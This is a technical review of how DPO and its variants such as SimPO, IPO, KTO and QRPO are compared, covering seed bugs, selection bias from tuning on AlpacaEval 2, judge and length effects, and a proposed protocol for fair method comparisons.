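Li found after the experiments that changing the seed had not changed the order of the training data. The PyTorch component that shuffles the data uses seed 0 by default, and Li's software never passed it the run's seed. As a result, three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters all scored exactly 51.18%.

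Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at this size with three seeds each. The methods' ranking stayed the same, but for both DPO and SimPO, the original score was higher than the scores of all three new runs. SimPO's score fell from 43.44% to an average of 38.67%.

The bug's effect on the 20-loss experiment is less clear. Li reports that for 12 of the losses, all five seeds ended with identical training loss, and attributes this to the bug. Yet accuracy varies between seeds for every loss in the results, even though the models always output the most probable token when answering. The preprint doesn't explain this variation. If the five runs weren't independent, the p-values are unreliable.

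DPO's standard deviation was also much smaller in the corrected runs, at 0.61 points instead of 2.27. If the smaller figure is right, ORPO's lead would easily pass the Bonferroni threshold. The worst corrected IPO run beat the best corrected DPO run by 2.4 points, which is another hint that the loss can matter.

### SimPO moves from last to first

Li also compared methods at four model sizes. The first four columns of scores use a strict rule that accepts only answers in the expected format. The last uses a flexible rule that accepts other formats:

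| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.56% | 31.16% | 10.69% | 75.82% | – |
| SFT | 33.97% | **54.36%** | **18.35%** | 76.42% | 80.29% |
| DPO | 33.97% | 49.08% | 14.44% | 83.85% | **84.99%** |
| IPO | **34.50%** | 52.24% | – | 81.35% | 83.09% |
| KTO | 33.81% | 51.15% | 15.31% | 80.21% | 82.49% |
| SimPO | 26.08% | 38.67% | 6.90% | **85.82%** | 80.97% |

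Under the strict scoring rule, SimPO is last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B, which Li calls a complete reversal caused by model size. But under the flexible rule, DPO is first at 7B and SimPO is only fourth. Li points out that the strict scores partly measure whether a model writes its answer in the right format. Under both rules, SimPO catches up with the other methods as models grow.

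The training procedure also changed at 7B. Li trained all the weights of the models up to 3B, but trained the 7B models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA may limit how far a model drifts from its starting point, which could matter most for SimPO because its loss doesn't penalise drift. This could explain why SimPO did so well at 7B with the same unsuitable beta, though nobody has tested it.

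To separate the effect of LoRA from that of size, Li trained three methods at 3B with and without LoRA and found little difference. However, the strict scores mostly reflect formatting, since the 3B model scored 62.9% with the flexible rule and 10.7% with the strict one before any training. The LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO are also identical to those of the original full-training runs, 18.04% and 6.90%. Exact matches for two of the three methods would be quite a coincidence, and Li doesn't comment on them in the preprint. Li did not train a 7B model without LoRA or repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seed bug.

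### From GSM8K to MATH

At 1.5B, five methods' GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points. SimPO scored lowest, and SGRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method that learns from answers the model generates during training, scored highest (58.00%). On MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems, the scores spanned 0.54 points and SimPO came second. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so that order could easily be due to chance.

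Li takes this as evidence that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. That seems right, but a small spread between methods can also mean that none of them had much effect. On three general-knowledge and common-sense tests, every trained model's average was within 0.29 points of the untrained model's 59.30%. Li gives no MATH score for the untrained model, so we can't check whether training changed anything there.

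SimPO accounts for more than half of the 19.3-point spread. The other methods span 8.9 points, and DPO, IPO and KTO are within 3.2 points of each other.

Papers about DPO variants usually train models on a wide range of chat requests and test them on similar ones, so their setup is closer to the GSM8K experiment than to the MATH one. But Li used no judge benchmark, so the experiments don't show whether a variant that leads on AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench would keep its lead in a comparison like Li's.

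### Four methods on thirteen benchmarks

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on Mistral 7B, starting from the pretrained model, an SFT model and an instruction-tuned model. Its 13 benchmarks included MT-Bench. The paper appeared at a student research workshop in 2025.

They trained every model for one epoch with a learning rate of 5e-7, a beta of 0.1 and a batch size of 8. They don't describe a hyperparameter search for any method, so they appear to have tried only one configuration for each. Unlike Li, they don't report repeated runs with different seeds.

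Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods from all three starting points, but their tables don't fully support this. When training started from the instruction-tuned model, IPO scored 7.60 on MT-Bench, DPO and KTO both scored 7.51, and CPO scored 7.08. The top three scores are too close to rank the methods on a benchmark this small. In the reasoning results for the SFT model, the paper reports averages of 68.83% for KTO and 65.64% for DPO, but DPO's seven scores average 68.29%. This correction reduces KTO's lead from 3.2 points to 0.5.

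KTO's advantage on GSM8K is larger. Starting from the SFT model, KTO scored 34.72%, IPO 31.31% and DPO 30.62%. Starting from the pretrained model, KTO scored 42.15%, DPO 36.01% and IPO 19.86%, which is below the SFT model's 26.76%. IPO may need an SFT stage, or a beta of 0.1 may be a bad choice for it without one. A few more runs with other beta values would have helped distinguish these explanations.

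One epoch may have been too much training for all of the methods. When Saeidi and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, all four methods did best on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 of the about 63,000 pairs. A comparison after the full epoch may therefore partly measure how much each method deteriorates with too much training.

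## Do the rankings hold on prompts and judges that were not used for tuning?

Suppose researchers tune DPO and a new variant on AlpacaEval 2, and the variant ends up five points ahead. To find out whether the lead depends on that benchmark, someone has to score the same two models on prompts, or with a judge, that played no part in the choice. Such tests differ in what they can rule out:

| Test | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
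|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same judge | Luck with the old prompts | The variant suits this judge |
| Same prompts, new judge | The variant suits only the first judge | Luck with the prompts, or a bias that both judges share |
| New prompts, new judge | Luck with the old prompts, or a fit to the first judge alone | A bias that both judges share |
| New prompts, human votes | As above, and biases that only language-model judges have | Biases of the people who vote |

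None of these tests removes luck with the training seed.

The studies below mostly use a second benchmark instead of writing new prompts like those in the first. If a variant leads on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, luck with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is unlikely to be the main reason. If it leads only on AlpacaEval 2, the reason is less clear. The lead may have been luck, the variant may be worse at Arena-Hard's more technical questions, or the scores may be too close to rank.

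### DICE swaps its selection set and its test set

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct of these tests. DICE has a hyperparameter that its rivals lack, the share of old preference pairs mixed into each round's new training data. They call this share gamma, but it is unrelated to SimPO's gamma, which is a margin in the loss. They worried that tuning the share on AlpacaEval 2 might give DICE an unfair advantage there. So they chose the share that scored best on AlpacaEval 2 and checked its score on Arena-Hard, then chose the best share on Arena-Hard and checked it on AlpacaEval 2.

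Both the prompts and the judge change in this test. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2, while the open model Mistral Large judged Arena-Hard to save money. The scores are length-controlled win rates:

| Share of old pairs | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.88% | 17.6% | 26.93% | **39.1%** |
| 0.1 | – | – | **27.55%** | **39.1%** |
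| 0.25 | 17.87% | 16.1% | 24.78% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | **20.71%** | **18.4%** | 23.59% | 32.2% |
| 0.75 | 16.90% | 14.9% | 22.57% | 27.4% |
| 1 | 13.40% | 13.0% | 22.50% | 24.5% |

Chen and colleagues report that the share chosen on one benchmark was also the best on the other in all four combinations of model and benchmark role. These count as only two successes, one for each model, because if a share of 0.5 is best on both benchmarks, choosing on either one must give the best result on the other. The Llama 3 success also depends on a tie, since a share of 0 did equally well on Arena-Hard and a researcher choosing on that benchmark could have picked it instead.

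The rest of the table is more convincing than the count of four. For Zephyr, all five shares rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the orders were unrelated. For Llama 3, the orders match apart from the tie.

The selection-bias formula would predict this. Scores differ between shares by up to 7.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 for Zephyr and 5.1 for Llama 3, so luck has little influence on which end of the range scores higher. Luck could still decide the order of the top two shares, since Zephyr's best share leads the next by only 0.8 points on Arena-Hard and their confidence intervals overlap.

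The Zephyr scores also seem to come from different numbers of training rounds. A share of 0.5 scored 20.71% after two rounds, while a share of 1 scored 13.40% after one round and fell to 4.58% after a second. In a separate experiment that appears to cover only one round, shares of 0 and 0.5 scored almost the same (18.88% and 19.03%), so the gap between them in the table may come mainly from the second round.

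The choice of round also transferred well to Arena-Hard. Chen and colleagues ran DICE and three rival methods for two rounds on both starting models. In seven of the eight combinations of method and model, the round that scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 also scored higher on Arena-Hard.

We can use the same results to check whether DICE's lead over its rivals holds. The table takes each method's better round on AlpacaEval 2 and shows that model's score on both benchmarks:

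| Method | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | **20.71%** | **18.45%** | **27.55%** | **39.13%** |
| DPO on new pairs, with the starting model as judge | 15.36% | 13.96% | 21.80% | 27.99% |
| More DPO on the old pairs | 13.40% | 14.13% | 21.04% | 24.04% |
| More DPO on the old pairs, with an updated reference | 13.40% | 13.10% | 22.50% | 23.55% |
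| Starting model | 12.69% | 10.17% | 18.20% | 22.32% |

Between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, DICE's lead over the next method falls slightly for Zephyr, from 5.4 points to 4.3, and more than doubles for Llama 3, from 5.1 to 11.1. The order of the other methods changes. On Llama 3, updating the reference comes second on AlpacaEval 2 but fourth on Arena-Hard. This is not very surprising, because the three other methods are within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2.

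All these methods use DPO's loss and differ in their training data or reference model, so the test gives little evidence about how DPO variants with different losses rank. Chen and colleagues also trained Zephyr with IPO, KTO and a hinge loss, but report only AlpacaEval 2 scores for those models. On the old pairs, DPO had the lowest length-controlled win rate of the four losses, at 13.40%, and IPO the highest, at 14.83%. On the pairs that DICE generated, DPO had the highest, at 19.03%, with IPO at 18.51%. Scoring these eight models on Arena-Hard would have shown whether either order held there.

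### SimPO's lead over DPO on other prompts

Meng and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so their Arena-Hard scores test new prompts but not a new judge. Even the prompts may not have been fresh, because the SimPO paper doesn't name the score that guided tuning. SimPO's lead over DPO, in points, was:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
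|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +6.4 | +6.2 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +5.3 | +4.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | +3.8 | +7.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | +4.4 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, second version | +5.5 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | +4.6 | +0.2 | – |

SimPO is ahead of DPO on Arena-Hard in every row. In the first three rows, their confidence intervals don't overlap, so the lead is very unlikely to be an artifact of AlpacaEval's prompts. In the last three, the lead is too small to distinguish from noise.

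SimPO's lead over DPO for Mistral-Instruct is 5.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.7 on Arena-Hard, but the difference between these leads doesn't measure how much tuning inflated the first. Arena-Hard has harder questions and a different opponent, so all the win rates are lower and a point there isn't equivalent to a point on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO's odds of beating the opponent are about 1.3 times DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 times on Arena-Hard, so its lead in odds is no smaller on Arena-Hard.

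Meng and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps in the second Llama-3-Instruct version to a strong starting model and better preference data, which make the choice of loss function matter less. They also point out that DPO and SimPO have the same raw win rate, 47.5%, on AlpacaEval 2 in that setting. SimPO's lead therefore disappears on the same prompts when the score is not corrected for length.

### Length control changes the order more than new prompts do

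The rankings of all nine methods suggest that length control matters a great deal in the other settings too. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the methods' order on Arena-Hard and their order on each version of the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, calculated from the published scores:

| Setting | Arena-Hard and length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard and raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.77 |
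| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, second version | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The two Base settings are missing because the SimPO paper's main and detailed results give different scores for several methods in those settings. For example, CPO's length-controlled win rate for Llama-3-Base is 10.8% in one set of results and 12.3% in the other. DPO's scores are the same in both, and SimPO's differ by at most 0.1 points.

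In the Mistral-Instruct setting, the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking barely predicts the Arena-Hard ranking. R-DPO falls from second place to last, and CPO rises from eighth to first, with 22.6% against SimPO's 21.0%. Raw win rates on the same AlpacaEval prompts agree fairly well with Arena-Hard, so the new prompts probably don't explain the reordering. Neither the raw win rates nor the Arena-Hard scores correct for length, which probably helps CPO's long answers.

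These correlations are rough because each uses only nine methods and many of the scores are within a point of each other. CPO's lead over SimPO on Arena-Hard is within the noise, and so is IPO's lead in the second Llama-3-Instruct version (36.6% to SimPO's 36.5%). SimPO has the highest length-controlled win rate in all five Mistral and Llama settings, but the highest Arena-Hard score in only three.

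### A new judge for the same prompts

Meng and colleagues also graded MT-Bench with two judges, so the judge changed while the prompts stayed the same. In Mistral-Instruct, GPT-4 Turbo scored SimPO highest, at 6.6, while GPT-4 gave it 7.6 and scored four other methods higher. In the second Llama-3-Instruct version, GPT-4 gave SimPO the lowest score of the nine methods, 8.0, although SimPO had won on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.5 points. But GPT-4's scores for all nine lie between 8.0 and 8.3, which is too close for 80 questions to establish an order.

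The RainbowPO experiments are better evidence because they used AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. In those experiments, SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO nearly vanished when Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Judges often agree more closely than this, as they did on most DPO configurations in Mahadik and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments. But those configurations were all settings of one method, and their answers may differ less in style than answers from two different methods.

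### Human votes for the Gemma model

Meng and colleagues submitted one SimPO model, based on Gemma-2-9B-it, to Chatbot Arena. It ranked 25th, while the original Gemma model ranked 36th, and in September 2024 it was first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The team had used only automated metrics during development, so the Arena votes tested the model on new prompts with human judges. The votes show that SimPO training improved this model for real users, so its benchmark gains did not come only from fitting GPT-4 Turbo's preferences.

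The votes don't show that SimPO is better than DPO, because Meng and colleagues report no Arena result for their DPO version of the same model. The automated scores suggest that it would have risen too:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| With DPO | 67.8% | 58.9% |
| With SimPO | 72.4% | 59.1% |

DPO achieved about 78% of SimPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 99% of its gain on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Chatbot Arena. If human votes followed the Arena-Hard scores, voters would have rated the two models almost equally.

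A direct comparison would need a fairly large number of votes. If people truly preferred SimPO's answer 55% of the time, about 400 votes would put the result two standard errors from a tie. At 52%, it would take about 2,500.

### DPO beats SimPO after training on weaker models' answers

Results differ again on benchmarks without a judge. Meng and colleagues tested their models on six, including MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. SimPO's average was within 0.7 points of DPO's in four settings and 1.4 points higher in the fifth, the second Llama-3-Instruct version. SimPO was never the best of the nine methods. We can't tell from these tests whether its chat lead was luck, because a method can improve conversation without improving maths. A small gap can also mean that training barely affected the skill, as may be true of Li's MATH results.

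In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and SimPO on a wider set of eleven benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. They mainly wanted to know whether a model can learn from preference pairs in which even the winning answer is no better than its own. They trained the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B on pairs of answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models, always treating the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as the winner and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as the loser. With DPO, training on these pairs worked as well as training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which used much stronger models.

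They then tried SimPO on the same pairs. Its grid had two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four combinations of beta and gamma, or 32 configurations in all. The values listed for DPO also multiply to 32. The results were:

| Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 28.4 | +7.7 |
| MATH | 42.6 | 40.6 | +2.0 |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 67.8 | +1.6 |
| GSM8K | 83.4 | 81.8 | +1.6 |
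| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 78.6 | 77.8 | +0.8 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 31.7 | 31.1 | +0.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 62.0 | 61.4 | +0.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.7 | 57.9 | −0.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.7 | 82.6 | −0.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 69.4 | 70.6 | −1.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.4 | 86.0 | −1.6 |
| Average | 63.4 | 62.4 | +1.0 |

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 70% of DPO's overall lead. Without it, the average gap is only 0.3 points.

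The comparison slightly favours DPO because Geng and colleagues trained its best configuration with five seeds and reported the best run, following the Tülu 3 team, but mention no such step for SimPO. Choosing the best of five seeds would explain the whole one-point lead only if the standard deviation of the eleven-benchmark average across seeds were about 0.9 points. The 7.7-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 is much harder to explain by luck.

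Geng and colleagues don't describe any separate data for choosing between these configurations, so their study is not a clean test on fresh prompts. It does show that the ranking can reverse on the same benchmark when the training setup changes. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the SimPO paper but trails it by 7.7 here. Geng and colleagues used a different starting model, different preference pairs and length-normalised DPO. That version of DPO had nearly matched SimPO in the SimPO paper's Mistral-Base setting.

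They note that the Tülu 3 team also got slightly smaller gains from SimPO than from DPO. This supports their result somewhat, but not independently, because the two studies share a starting model, an evaluation suite and much of the tuning procedure.

One of their smaller experiments did separate tuning from testing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, chose the hyperparameters by GSM8K accuracy alone, and kept seven other benchmarks for the final test. DPO gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and an average of 0.4 on the other seven. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers lost 0.8 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on the others. DPO therefore also ranked above supervised fine-tuning on the benchmarks that weren't used for tuning, although its gain was small and the experiment didn't include any DPO variants.

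### Scoring published models again

None of the SimPO, DICE and Delta Learning papers scores published models trained with several DPO variants on newly written prompts, which would be a useful test. DICE does a small part of this by rescoring the Llama-3-Base DPO model from the SimPO paper on Arena-Hard. The model got 22.3%, compared with the 15.9% reported in SimPO, but DICE used a different judge and corrected for length, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. DICE didn't rescore the SimPO model from the same setting, which would have shown whether its 7.5-point lead over the DPO model holds with a different judge.

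A modest number of new prompts could be enough to confirm a large lead. If two models are scored on 805 new prompts, each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, then the difference between the scores also has a standard error of 1.5 points. That is small enough to check whether a five-point lead is real.

Measuring how much tuning had inflated the lead is harder. Chance alone would make the old and new leads differ by about 2.1 points, which could easily hide one point of selection bias. Researchers would therefore have to average over many pairs of models. With 20 pairs, the standard error would fall to about half a point if the errors were independent, but it would be somewhat larger because all the models would answer the same prompts.

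## How can a paper choose settings without selecting on its test benchmark?

To tune without the test benchmark, researchers need prompts from outside both the benchmark and the training data, and a scorer that tracks answer quality better than validation loss does. Kaur and colleagues did this for supervised fine-tuning, using 100 held-out examples and AlpacaEval 2's judge. Several preference-optimisation papers have done it with other prompts and scorers.

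### A reward model on a validation split

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gives the most detailed procedure. It compares DPO and SimPO with two methods that train on numerical rewards, REBEL and its own QRPO. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards. QRPO learns from one response at a time. It replaces each reward with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher, which makes the normalising constant $Z(x)$, which DPO has to cancel, a known number that is the same for every prompt.

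Each method got 54 runs for each combination of starting model and dataset: three learning rates, three betas and six ways of preparing the training data. The data came either from the dataset's own responses or from new samples, paired in one of two ways, and each version could follow an extra round of supervised fine-tuning. With five checkpoints saved per run, every method had 270 candidates. Matrenok and colleagues chose among them as follows:

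1. They split about 2,000 held-out prompts into two halves, one for validation and one for testing.
2. They had each checkpoint answer the prompts three times and scored the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model.
3. For each of the six data settings, they kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the validation half.
4. From those six, they kept the ones within a one-sided 98% confidence interval of the best reward.
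5. They cut this shortlist to the checkpoints within a one-sided 80% interval of the best length-controlled reward, which removes the linear effect of answer length. If several were left, they took the one with the highest plain reward.
6. They reported the chosen checkpoint's reward on the test half and ran it on AlpacaEval 2.

If the errors are normally distributed, the two cutoffs are about 2.05 and 0.84 standard errors below the best score. With the shortlist, a checkpoint isn't chosen for a tiny lead in reward when another does much better after correcting for length.

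Matrenok and colleagues fixed SimPO's margin at 0.5 to give it the same number of trials as DPO, but equal trials don't guarantee equally good ranges. They also tried a beta of 10, and if 0.5 is gamma itself, the target gap at that beta is a sixth of what Meng and colleagues used. The count of 54 leaves out the preliminary experiments on another chat dataset that determined QRPO's range of betas.

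These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The responses in Magpie-Air, one of the two datasets, come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (Tülu 3 SFT), Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | **50.6%** |
| Llama 8B (Tülu 3 SFT), UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | **49.8%** |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | **44.4%** |
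| Mistral 7B Instruct, UltraFeedback | **38.8%** | **38.8%** | 31.5% | **38.8%** |

This is a rare comparison of DPO and SimPO that gives both methods equal trials and doesn't select on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO leads by 1.5, 7.6 and 1.9 points in three settings and ties with DPO in the fourth. The 7.6-point lead is as large as any in the SimPO paper, so SimPO's advantage doesn't depend on tuning with the benchmark's prompts. But the advantage is large in only one setting, and DPO's raw win rate is about four points higher than SimPO's in two of the four.

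Matrenok and colleagues report standard errors of 0.1 to 0.4 points for these win rates. Gorbatovski and colleagues report 0.7 to 0.8 for the same measure, so the smaller figures probably leave out most of the variation due to the choice of prompts. QRPO's leads over SimPO, which are at most 2.8 points, are less certain than the smaller standard errors suggest.

The procedure has two weaknesses. First, ArmoRM supplied most of the training signal as well as the selection scores, so the search could favour models that had learned to exploit ArmoRM's quirks. On Mistral with Magpie-Air, SimPO's chosen checkpoint had the lowest length-controlled reward of the four methods but the second-highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, so selecting by ArmoRM may have missed a SimPO checkpoint that GPT-4 Turbo would have rated higher. Second, the three repetitions only resample a trained model's answers. Matrenok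 and colleagues trained each configuration once because repeating the runs would have taken too much compute, so a configuration could still be selected thanks to a lucky training run.

### A judge on held-out prompts

Matrenok and colleagues write that earlier work on offline alignment had not used separate data for training, selection and testing. But at least one DPO paper, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), had come close. In it, researchers at Meta and New York University trained models to obey word limits. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and at the end of each epoch, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge each one's answers to 253 validation prompts from various sources.

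The researchers scored each checkpoint on two versions of these prompts. On the plain version, the judge compared the checkpoint's answers with the previous checkpoint's. On a version with word limits, the judge compared them with answers from strong models such as Claude 3 Opus. The researchers averaged the two win rates and stopped training when the average fell.

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one, and stopping when the win rate falls, can end training too soon. Suppose the second checkpoint beats the first on 60% of prompts and the third beats the second on 55%. The model is still improving, but the rule would stop training because the win rate fell by five points. Comparing every checkpoint with the same opponent avoids this problem. Noise can also trigger the rule, since a win rate near 50% on 253 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. The rule could instead wait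 for two or three falls in a row, then go back to the best checkpoint.

The researchers describe this procedure only for checkpoints. They searched learning rates from 5e-7 to 5e-6 without saying how they chose the final one.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to hyperparameters as well. It studies the part of a loss that makes bad responses less probable, and proposes cDPO, a DPO variant that changes that part's weight over time. Training starts by only raising the winner's probability and gradually shifts to only lowering the loser's. The steps at which the shift begins and ends are two new hyperparameters.

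One paper chose hyperparameters and checkpoints by win rate against the SFT model on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, and states that it did not use AlpacaEval scores for this. It then trained with three seeds and reported the average AlpacaEval win rate, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Its description of the selection doesn't give the number of held-out prompts or name the judge that scored the responses to them.

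Wang and colleagues also published AlpacaEval results for schedules they had not selected. These scored between 83.6% and 87.9% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 72.1% for DPO, and between 69.5% and 77.5% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 67.1% for DPO. The choice of schedule therefore can't explain the whole lead on either model. But the researchers don't say whether DPO got as many trials as cDPO, and they used raw win rates, so longer answers could account for part of the gain.

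### Publishing every epoch

Researchers can avoid choosing a checkpoint by reporting all of them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* introduces PEPO, which divides the preference pairs among several small adapters and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability. The researchers plot the AlpacaEval 2 win rate after every epoch, for DPO and for PEPO with different numbers of adapters. DPO's win rate rises over the first few epochs and then drops sharply. With enough adapters (three for the Llama model and two for the 7B models), PEPO's win rate rises and then levels off.

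Readers can use these curves to compare the methods at the number of epochs they plan to train for. If one curve is above the other throughout, the choice of epoch can't change which method wins.

The paper returns to choosing when it compares PEPO with two other methods designed to prevent the same decline. There it uses each method's best epoch on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with an added SFT term |
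|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | **76.1%** | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | **87.2%** | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Each score has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Picking the best of five equally good epochs would add at most about 1.9 points by luck, and all three methods benefit from the same rule. PEPO's smallest lead, 4.4 points, is too large to be explained by that luck. However, taking the best epoch favours a method that peaks briefly and then declines, because a user without the benchmark might miss the peak.

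Publishing every epoch's score works less well with many hyperparameters. Twelve configurations with five epochs each give 60 scores per method, and readers still need a rule for choosing among them.

### What a smaller selection set costs

At a win rate of 25%, a score on 250 prompts has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 on AlpacaEval's 805. Selecting on the smaller set will therefore lead to a worse configuration more often. If one of two configurations is truly 2 points better and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the worse one will score higher about 23% of the time on 250 prompts and about 10% of the time on 805.

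A wrong choice lowers the chosen model's expected score, but the test score remains an unbiased estimate of how good that model is. The table uses the earlier example of ten candidates whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Gains are relative to a typical candidate, and the last column counts the comparisons that the judge has to make:

| Procedure | True gain | Gain in reported score | Standard error of reported score | Judgements |
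|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and report on all 805 prompts | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8,050 |
| Choose on 250 other prompts, report on all 805 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3,305 |
| Choose on 402 of the 805, report on the other 403 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4,423 |
| Cross-fit over the two halves | 2.4 | 2.4 | About 1.5 | 8,050 |

Choosing on 250 other prompts lowers real quality by half a point but removes 0.8 points of inflation. It also needs less than half as many judgements, because only the chosen model answers the full benchmark. With 1,000 selection prompts, as in the validation half used for QRPO, the true gain would be 2.8 points.

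The loss of quality matters even less in a comparison between methods, because it affects both. If the standard deviation of true scores across configurations is 2 points for one method and 1 point for the other, using 250 prompts instead of 805 changes the gap between the methods by less than 0.2 points.

These figures assume that the selection prompts are the same kind as the benchmark's. If true scores on the two kinds of prompt correlate at only 0.8, the gain from choosing settings on 250 prompts falls from 2.2 points to about 1.8.

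### Splitting AlpacaEval or cross-fitting

Researchers can choose a configuration on a random half of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and report its score on the other half, which avoids having to find similar prompts elsewhere. The score is noisier, with a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 1.5, and is hard to compare with published scores, which cover the full set.

Cross-fitting uses every prompt both to choose a configuration and to evaluate one. Researchers split the prompts into halves A and B and score every configuration on both. They take the configuration that does best on A and record its score on B, then take the one that does best on B and record its score on A. The average of the two recorded scores has no selection bias, because each score comes from prompts that weren't used to choose that configuration. To compare two methods, they would do this for each method with the same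 split.

If the same configuration wins on both halves, the cross-fitted score is just that configuration's ordinary score on all 805 prompts (only approximately for length-controlled win rates, since each half needs its own regression). The correction comes from the cases in which the halves have different winners. A configuration that wins on A but not on B tends to score low on B, and over many repetitions these low scores balance the high scores that occur when the same configuration wins both halves by luck.

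When the two halves lead to different choices, the average describes two different models. That is acceptable for a claim about a method, but less useful to someone who wants to release a model. Cross-fitting also requires the list of configurations to stay fixed. If researchers look at all the scores and then add a few more learning rates, both halves have influenced the search.

None of the papers described above split AlpacaEval 2 or cross-fitted on it. For most researchers, a separate set of prompts is cheaper and easier to explain than either method.

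### A protocol for comparing two methods

Suppose researchers want to compare DPO and SimPO on one starting model and one preference dataset, and can afford 12 trials of each. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the trials before training.** They draw 12 configurations per method at random from ranges that suit it. For DPO, beta could run from 0.003 to 0.1. For SimPO, it could run from 2 to 10, with gamma between 0.1 and 0.8 times beta. Both methods get the same span of learning rates and a choice of one or three epochs. This prevents one method from winning through a larger search or because its rival used copied settings. SimPO still has one more hyperparameter to cover with the same 12 draws. If a winning value lies at the edge of its range, both methods should get the same number of extra trials.
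2. **Choose on separate prompts.** They collect 250 prompts that appear in neither the training data nor AlpacaEval 2, and remove near-duplicates of both. A judge compares every model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, and the configuration with the highest length-controlled win rate represents its method. AlpacaEval's prompts then have no influence on the choice, though noise may still make it a poor one.
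3. **Retrain the chosen configuration with three new seeds.** They leave the original run out of the results, because it may have been a lucky one. If the 12 configurations are equally good, but luck in training makes the models' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the model chosen on 250 prompts will be about 0.7 points better than a typical run.
4. **Run the benchmark once.** They score the six new models on AlpacaEval 2 and report each score as well as the average for each method. They don't return to tuning if the result disappoints them, because that would turn the test set into a selection set.
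5. **Publish every trial.** They release the 24 selection scores and settings, including failed runs, and describe any preliminary experiments. Readers can then see whether the ranges were wide enough and how each method would have done with fewer trials. They still have to trust the researchers not to leave anything out, such as earlier versions of a new loss.

This takes 30 training runs instead of 24, but only 10,830 judgements instead of the 19,320 needed to score all 24 trials on AlpacaEval 2. Researchers with less computing power could stop weak configurations early, as long as they apply the same rule to both methods.

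The result may still be inconclusive. If the difference between two models has a standard error of 1.5 points from the prompts and each method's scores vary by 1 point between seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A lead would have to be about 3.5 points to be two standard errors from zero. Most of the remaining noise comes from the prompts, so more seeds would help little, and averaging over a second benchmark would help more.

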